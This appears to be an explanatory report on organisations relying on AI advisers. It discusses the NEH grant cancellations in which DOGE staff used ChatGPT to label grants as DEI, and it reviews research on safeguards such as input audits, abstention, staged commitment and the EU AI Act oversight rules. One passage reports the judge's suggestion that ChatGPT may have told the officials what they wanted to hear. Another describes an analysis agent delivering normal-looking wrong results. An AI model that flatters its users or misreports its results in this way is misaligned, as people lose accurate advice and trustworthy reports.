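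Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. So bad results led people to invest more, mainly when the original choice was their own.

After bad results, students who had chosen the division themselves gave it about $3.6 million more than those who had inherited it. The difference was less than $1 million after good results. People who choose a division presumably believe in it more, but this probably does not explain the larger gap, because the same preference should also appear after good results. A struggling division may really need more research money, but that does not explain why responsibility for the first choice made so much difference. The students were spending imaginary money and had no AI adviser, so the experiment is better evidence that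 the mechanism exists than of how large its effect would be in a boardroom.

An announcement strengthens this tendency, because the people who made the decision would now have to admit the error to staff, landlords and investors. It also makes the decision more expensive to reverse. Suppose one of the retailer's fifteen shops would earn £240,000 over the rest of its lease when collection orders are counted. Before the announcement, taking it off the closure list costs nothing. Just after the announcement, when staff have begun to leave, keeping it open might cost £100,000, so directors who refuse to do so would lose the company £140,000. Once the shop has closed and the landlord has a new tenant, reopening nearby might cost £300,000, and directors would be right to refuse because that is more than the shop would earn.

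An AI adviser could increase or reduce escalation of commitment. Directors who feel that the adviser made the decision may find it easier to abandon, like the students who inherited their decision. But if they have publicly praised the adviser's analysis, they also have that praise to defend.

### The humanities grants

In the first days of April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars and institutions lost grants totalling over $100 million from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research and education. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal judge Colleen McMahon calls this the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history.

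NEH normally makes grants slowly. Outside experts review each proposal, staff make recommendations, a council made up of the chair and up to 26 private citizens considers them, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only a couple of grants being cancelled in about two decades, each time because the recipient had broken the terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to DEI and related subjects. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, the cost-cutting body behind the artificial-intelligence review of Veterans Affairs contracts, met NEH's leaders. Neither man had any experience of government or of awarding grants.

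Fox then gave ChatGPT a spreadsheet's short description of each grant that staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications. Cavanaugh thought the spreadsheet's descriptions were thorough.

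One project was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes and added the tag "#DEI", but its reason mentioned only the industry's influence on city officials, waste management and infrastructure codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old medical books so that readers could still lift their paper flaps on screen, on the grounds that this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The words "at all" in the prompt invited a yes for any faint connection, which may explain the second answer but hardly explains the first. Judge McMahon raises the possibility, without making a finding, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests which answer the two men wanted.

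Fox copied the reasons into the list of grants to cancel and sent it to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. McDonald did not know the reasons came from ChatGPT, but he could see that some made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the stated reason showed no connection with DEI, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". In the same email he acknowledged that the decision was Fox and Cavanaugh's. Cavanaugh later testified that they both rejected McDonald's recommendation.

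McDonald, the agency's formal head, had partly opposed the cancellations but had little room to resist them. The day before, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on their side. Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Fox sent most of the cancellation letters on 2 April from an email address outside the agency's system. The letters carried McDonald's name as signatory, which DOGE staff had typed in.

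### Trust or cover?

The case may be an extreme example of over-reliance on a poorly informed adviser, or officials may have wanted to cancel almost everything and used ChatGPT to supply the reasons.

The best test is what happened when ChatGPT answered that a grant was not DEI. The American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is one side's account, but it draws on sworn testimony and the original spreadsheets. Fox put 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT. His combined list then had 1,057 grants marked as DEI, because either ChatGPT had answered yes or NEH staff had given them a rating. Fox and Cavanaugh then also cancelled nearly all of the roughly 400 grants that neither ChatGPT nor the staff had flagged. They spared only about 40 grants in total, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

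Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. A false yes from ChatGPT therefore removed a grant's chance of being among the 40 kept, but that chance was only about one in ten for grants without a flag. Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance counts only advice that differs from what a person would have done anyway, and by that measure ChatGPT had little influence on the outcome.

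Other evidence supports this. Before the first meeting, Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He testified that the later review was meant to find more grants to terminate. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh".

The evidence that Fox trusted ChatGPT is that Fox left its odd reasons uncorrected, but someone who didn't care whether they were sound would have done the same. On balance, Fox was using ChatGPT more as cover than as a trusted adviser, so the case is weak evidence about how often sincere managers follow bad advice.

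This case is better evidence about correction. On 1 April McDonald noticed the errors and reported them in writing to the people with the power to stop the cancellations, before most of the letters went out. Fox's message makes it doubtful that he could do so safely. The correction failed because Fox and Cavanaugh did not want it. The four conditions are necessary, but they are not enough when the people in charge do not mind being wrong about the facts.

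### What the court decided

The grant holders and three scholarly associations sued in May 2025. That July McMahon suspended the cancellations and barred the agency from spending the money on anything else, so the cancellations could still be reversed later. The use of ChatGPT came to light more slowly. The government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. In December McMahon ordered it to search again, and it handed over about 3,700 more.

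On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they penalised grant holders for their viewpoints. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because they singled out grants based on characteristics such as race, sex and religion. Congress had also never given DOGE the authority to cancel NEH grants. The government had argued that the review lawfully carried out the president's orders and that McDonald had made the final decisions.

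None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT's accuracy. Its answers were part of the evidence of how officials selected the grants, but more accurate answers would not have given DOGE legal authority or made it lawful to punish a viewpoint. The ruling is therefore not a precedent for overturning a decision because an AI adviser was wrong.

Judge McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters cancelling the grants but did not require it to pay the grants immediately (Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, 2026). The agency has begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors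 Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal over the agency's closed programmes and staff cuts (American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*).

Restoring the money cannot undo all the harm. Katalin Balog, a philosophy professor, alleges that her grant required her to take leave from teaching, and she lost the remaining payments partway through the year. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow in Chicago, turned down other major work for a research fellowship that depended on $30,000 from the agency, then lost the fellowship.

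## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The safeguards most likely to catch a bad input compare the adviser's information with something outside the file. Input audits do this before the advice arrives, and staged decisions do it afterwards by letting the organisation see early results before it commits everything. Many of the safeguards researchers have tested instead make people think harder about the advice. These take some time and patience, and can catch errors that a careful reader could find in the material at hand, but they would probably not have shown the retailer's board that collection orders were missing.

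### Auditing the inputs

In the earlier example, a company took 14 months to recognise a stale data source because it waited for the results of its decisions. Suppose it instead picks one decision in five at random and has someone check the inputs, with an 80% chance of spotting the fault. If the fault affects every decision, the chance of finding it at any one decision is

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

so the company finds it after 1 / 0.16, or about six, decisions on average. At four decisions a month, that takes six to seven weeks. About one time in ten, the fault survives 13 decisions, or just over three months.

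The stale source caused 15 extra wrong decisions in every hundred. The company therefore makes about one extra error before an audit finds the fault, instead of eight. If an audit costs $600 and a wrong decision costs $10,000, the audits cost about $5,800 a year and save about $70,000 each time such a fault appears. They pay for themselves if that happens more than about once in twelve years.

Random audits take longer to find faults that affect few decisions. If the stale source feeds only a quarter of them, the company needs 25 decisions on average, or about six months, to find the fault. An automatic check of each file's date would catch a fault this simple sooner and cost almost nothing.

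The calculation assumes that the auditor knows what a correct input looks like. An auditor who compared the retailer's sales file with its tills would have found a perfect match, because the tills had never recorded the collection orders. The 80% would have been 0%, however many audits were done. Accountants avoid this problem by tracing entries in the accounts back to real transactions, to check that the entries are genuine, and tracing real transactions forward to the accounts, to check that the accounts are complete. For the retailer, the second test would have meant watching a customer collect an order and then looking for that order in the file.

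A company probably doesn't know its own version of the 80% figure, but it can estimate it by planting known faults in some files and counting how many the auditors find. Few companies seem to prioritise this kind of work. ITPro reports that in GWI's survey research, only 27% of UK business leaders called making their data traceable and methodologically defensible a top priority.

### Advisers that sometimes stay silent

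An adviser that lacks the facts can decline to advise, perhaps after working through an evidence checklist like Colorado's. This may change how people treat its other advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this in an online experiment with 455 people, who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and pensions. One group saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions, while the other always received advice. Participants weren't told whether their choices were right. The researchers measured how often people switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two decisions.

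The 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest accepted 53.3% of recommendations if the adviser had sometimes been silent earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. The other participants accepted a smaller share after silence (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference could be chance. Silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than created new trust, because the self-rated experts who received advice every time became less willing to take it as the session went on.

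Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. The self-rated experts did report less effort when the adviser was sometimes silent, but in the statistical analysis this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Experts may instead have tired of pointless suggestions. In the cases where this adviser stayed silent, the comparison group's adviser recommended an alternative even to people who had already made an equally good choice.

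All of the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. With bad inputs, greater acceptance could do harm. Suppose an adviser would make 20 wrong recommendations, and that experts accept wrong advice at the same rates as sound advice. They would accept about eight of the 20 from an adviser that always made a recommendation. If the adviser stayed silent on only two of them, experts would accept about ten of the remaining 18. It would have to stay silent on at least six, or 30%, for experts to accept fewer wrong recommendations than they would from an adviser that was never silent. With a plain prompt, the AI systems in the Colorado study recognised only 15% of incomplete files.

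### Flagging a decision instead of recommending one

An adviser can also point out that a decision is critical and leave the choice to the person. An experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries compared this kind of help with direct advice (Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2025, cited in RealKM, 2026; summarised by the researchers in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*). In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as important but suggested no move. In a third set, the players had no help.

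Recommended moves helped most when they appeared, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Flags helped less at first, but players' later moves improved. Both kinds of help led to better results than none. For expert players, flags alone provided over 70% of the benefit of recommendations, while weaker players got less.

The researchers think that recommendations interrupted the players' own thinking and left them unprepared for the next position. Another, simpler reason may be that the players could not follow up the recommended moves well. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) points out that a strong chess engine chooses the move that is best if the best moves follow it. A human player may not find those moves, so an easier line could produce a better result. The paper derives a different rule for an adviser that can intervene only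 once, which is to choose the move with the best expected outcome given how this player is likely to continue. A company can likewise get a worse result from an AI system's plan if it lacks the staff to carry out the later steps.

The chess engine could see the whole position and was almost always right, so the experiment did not test whether flags help when an adviser's inputs are bad. An adviser with only till data could still have flagged the shops closest to the cut-off for closure, because small changes in sales would alter their ranking. A manager who looked into those shops might have discovered the collection orders. But someone needs time to investigate each flag, and managers may stop looking if there are too many flags.

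### Forming a judgement first

People who have already committed to an answer have something to compare the advice with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI adviser identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice with an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions.

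The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient. The figures for forcing combine all three obstacles.

| | No AI adviser | Advice straight away | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the adviser was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice about which ingredient to remove from 64% to 48%. The share who followed wrong advice on the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the adviser got wrong than people who had no adviser. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show that deciding first is better than a short wait.

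Later research has isolated the effect of making a judgement before seeing advice. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that those who judged a classroom scenario before seeing the AI recommendation were more accurate when it was misleading, and copied it less often. The benefit appeared mainly in those cases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements, but mainly compares people who judged before seeing any AI assessment with others who judged after seeing a wrong one. That comparison shows that wrong advice misleads people, but not that judging first protects them once they see it.

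Experts who judge first can still move a long way towards the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both on their own and with AI advice. The researchers measured

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI estimate − own estimate)

If an expert would estimate 30% alone but settles on 40% after seeing an AI estimate of 50%, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, and the advice had more influence under time pressure.

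Forcing has failed in at least one professional setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found that forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy such thinking.

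A board could limit the influence of an AI summary, at no cost, by putting the evidence ahead of it in its papers. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary of a product influenced people's opinions more when they read it before customers' reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. But if the file is faulty, directors who form their own judgement from it first will often reach the same conclusion as the adviser, and the agreement may reassure them. Judging first helps most when the people involved know something that is not in the file.

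### Listing the adviser's assumptions

An interface can show reviewers what an AI agent has assumed, so that they do not have to work it out from a long record of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes such an interface, developed through three studies with 12 people each. The agent browsed the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. With the original interface, which listed and summarised the agent's actions, people and agent together got the aquarium question wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

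The new interface listed the requirements of each task and the agent's assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, too little to be meaningful in a study of this size. When reviewers missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. In the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a clear list of assumptions may strengthen that impression.

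Making people work with the assumptions behind an AI system's plan has not clearly helped either. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group took short quizzes on the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

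According to the paper's summary, the quiz reduced over-reliance most effectively. However, the quiz group's over-reliance was significantly lower only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that did no exercise. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the quiz group's odds of an accurate review were less than half those of the group with no exercise. But the adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show the opposite, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. As published, the results are weak evidence for or against the quiz.

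Who reads the list of assumptions probably matters as much as how it is designed. If the retailer's adviser had stated its assumption that till sales captured a shop's full value, directors might well have accepted it, but the manager in charge of collections would have seen at once that it was false. Sending the assumptions to five people who run the operations concerned might take each of them ten minutes, which is little time compared with the harm of closing the wrong shop.

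### Stopping an analysis that conflicts with the data

Software catches some errors more easily than people do. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a system that sits between an AI agent and the data it analyses. The agent must declare which tables it is using and what it will do with them. RADAR records what the agent has found in the data and rejects any new step that conflicts with that record.

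Suppose an agent filters a table for customers in the "United States", but the country column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Ordinary software would run the filter, find no customers and perhaps report sales of zero. RADAR rejects the step and returns the two values that exist. It does this only if it has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a short preview may appear further down. It also stops an agent from combining two five-row tables without specifying how to match them, which would produce a normal-looking table of 25 rows.

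Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that checks its own work repeatedly, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. Both systems used DeepSeek V4 Flash. RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, and gave no result on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. The table shows how often each system's delivered results contained certain silent errors.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
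| Any silent error | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation of the data | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 17.6% | 15.6% |

RADAR prevented most of the transformation errors but few of the errors in choosing which data to use. The retailer made the second kind of error, and nothing in its file conflicted with the ranking. RADAR also searches files differently from DS-STAR, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed entirely to the checks, although silent errors rose when the researchers switched the checks off. RADAR scored 5.5 points lower than DS-STAR on the easier questions in one set of financial tasks. An organisation that prepares similar reports every month could write such checks once and reuse them, but the effort is harder to justify for a one-off decision such as a programme of closures.

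### Is a second AI system an independent check?

A second AI system that reads the same file as the first can, at best, provide an independent check on the first system's reasoning, but not on its inputs. Suppose an adviser makes 20 wrong recommendations, ten because it reasoned badly and ten because a figure in the file is false. If the second system catches eight of the reasoning errors but accepts the false figure, 12 wrong recommendations remain. A manager who assumed that the second system catches 80% of all errors would expect four to remain.

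Earlier evidence also suggests that an AI reviewer is more useful when it can check work against a separate source. A second agent that reviewed files made Colorado's claims system better at spotting missing facts because that agent could compare each file with official guidance. By contrast, the AI checker that approved a count of exactly 20 documents from 1920 had read the same incomplete search result as the agent it was checking. Yan and colleagues found that, despite DS-STAR's repeated checks, 405 of its 580 zero-scoring runs delivered a wrong result that looked normal. Those runs exclude errors that the checks corrected, so the figure does not measure how useful the checks were.

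Two models from different companies may also handle data in the same way, such as by treating a blank as zero. A different source of information is therefore likely to help more than a different model. If the retailer had given a second system the web division's orders by collection point, that system might have detected that some of the fifteen shops were busy, even if it ran the same model.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

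Human review costs more than a second AI system, so organisations often reserve it for cases in which the AI system is unsure. Researchers at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, estimated how much review this takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, used 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts below a chosen confidence level went to a reviewer. If the AI system handles a share c of cases alone and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, overall reliability is

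R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To show with statistical confidence that at least 76% of final verdicts would be right, Sonnet 5 needed people to review 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It was right on about 84% of the cases it kept, so

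R ≈ 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

The estimate is well above 76% because the researchers built in a safety margin. Higher targets soon required much more human review, and for a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but no reviewers took part. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. Reviewers who saw the AI system's verdict first might do worse. Sonnet 5 could still meet the 76% target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 81% of the time.

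This method relies on the AI system being less confident when it is wrong. The retailer's adviser had no information to indicate that its ranking was wrong, so its recommendations might all have passed without review. A company could have people review a small random sample along with the doubtful cases, as in the input audits, so that they have some chance of seeing confident mistakes.

### Committing in stages

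After accepting the advice, a board can still limit the damage by delaying the part of the decision that a bad input would be most likely to change. Suppose all fifteen shops are failing if the retailer's file is good, and that a failing shop loses £20,000 over six months. If the file is bad, four of the shops are worth keeping, and each would earn £240,000 over the rest of its lease. The company could close some shops now and wait six months to see what happens to online orders before closing the rest.

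| Plan | Cost of waiting if the file is good | Average gain if the file is bad | Worth doing if the chance of a bad file is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close five at random and hold back ten | £200,000 | £493,000 | 29% |
| Close eleven and hold back the four nearest the cut-off | £80,000 | £960,000 | 8% |

The second plan is cheaper and protects more, provided the shops worth keeping are the ones nearest the cut-off. That is likely if the missing orders are modest, because they could then change the ranking only of shops with borderline profits. Both calculations assume that the first closures reveal the fault. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone notices the fall in online orders, the threshold for the second plan rises from 8% to 14%.

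The company can improve that chance by writing down what has to be true for the decision to be right, with a date and a person for each check. One entry might read: "Customers near closed shops will keep ordering online. The head of web sales will compare orders by district eight weeks after the first closures." The entry takes a few minutes to write and directs attention to the web division's accounts.

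It also replaces a slow result with an early indicator. Suppose a district normally places 400 online orders a week. If orders arrive independently, the weekly figure varies by about 20 through chance alone, so a 10% fall, or 40 orders, is suggestive after one week. After four weeks, the shortfall is 160 orders against a chance variation of about 40, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Orders also vary with the weather and the season, so the company should compare these districts with ones that kept their shops. Even so, it could have a clear warning within two months instead of two quarters.

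Somebody then has to be able to act on the warning. In a GWI survey of business leaders reported by ITPro, 34% said responsibility is shared when an AI-informed decision goes wrong, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. Shared responsibility can easily leave nobody able to stop the next closure. Giving a named person authority to pause the programme would solve this. Preferably, that person should not have chosen the shops, since the business students who had inherited a failing investment put less additional money into it than those who had chosen it. Limiting the pause to two weeks, for example, would reduce the disruption from a false alarm.

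The case for these measures rests on arithmetic and on research into delay and commitment. None of the experiments on advice described here tested them in an organisation. How practical they are depends on the decision. For example, a company can close shops in stages, but it cannot test the purchase of a competitor by buying part of it first.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some safeguards compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems for selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit or deciding who receives public benefits. An adviser that ranks shops by profit would probably not count as high-risk.

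Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output. Awareness alone may achieve little, since warnings did not help the consultants who used GPT-4. In other experiments, payment combined with feedback helped people, as did knowing the adviser's accuracy.

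Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

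The duty on input data addresses bad inputs most directly, but it is narrower than an audit. A file of job applicants could be relevant and representative as a whole and still list outdated qualifications for one person. The requirement that overseers have authority may matter more in practice, because it covers cases where someone notices an error but cannot stop the decision.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so organisations should check the amended text to see which date applies to them.
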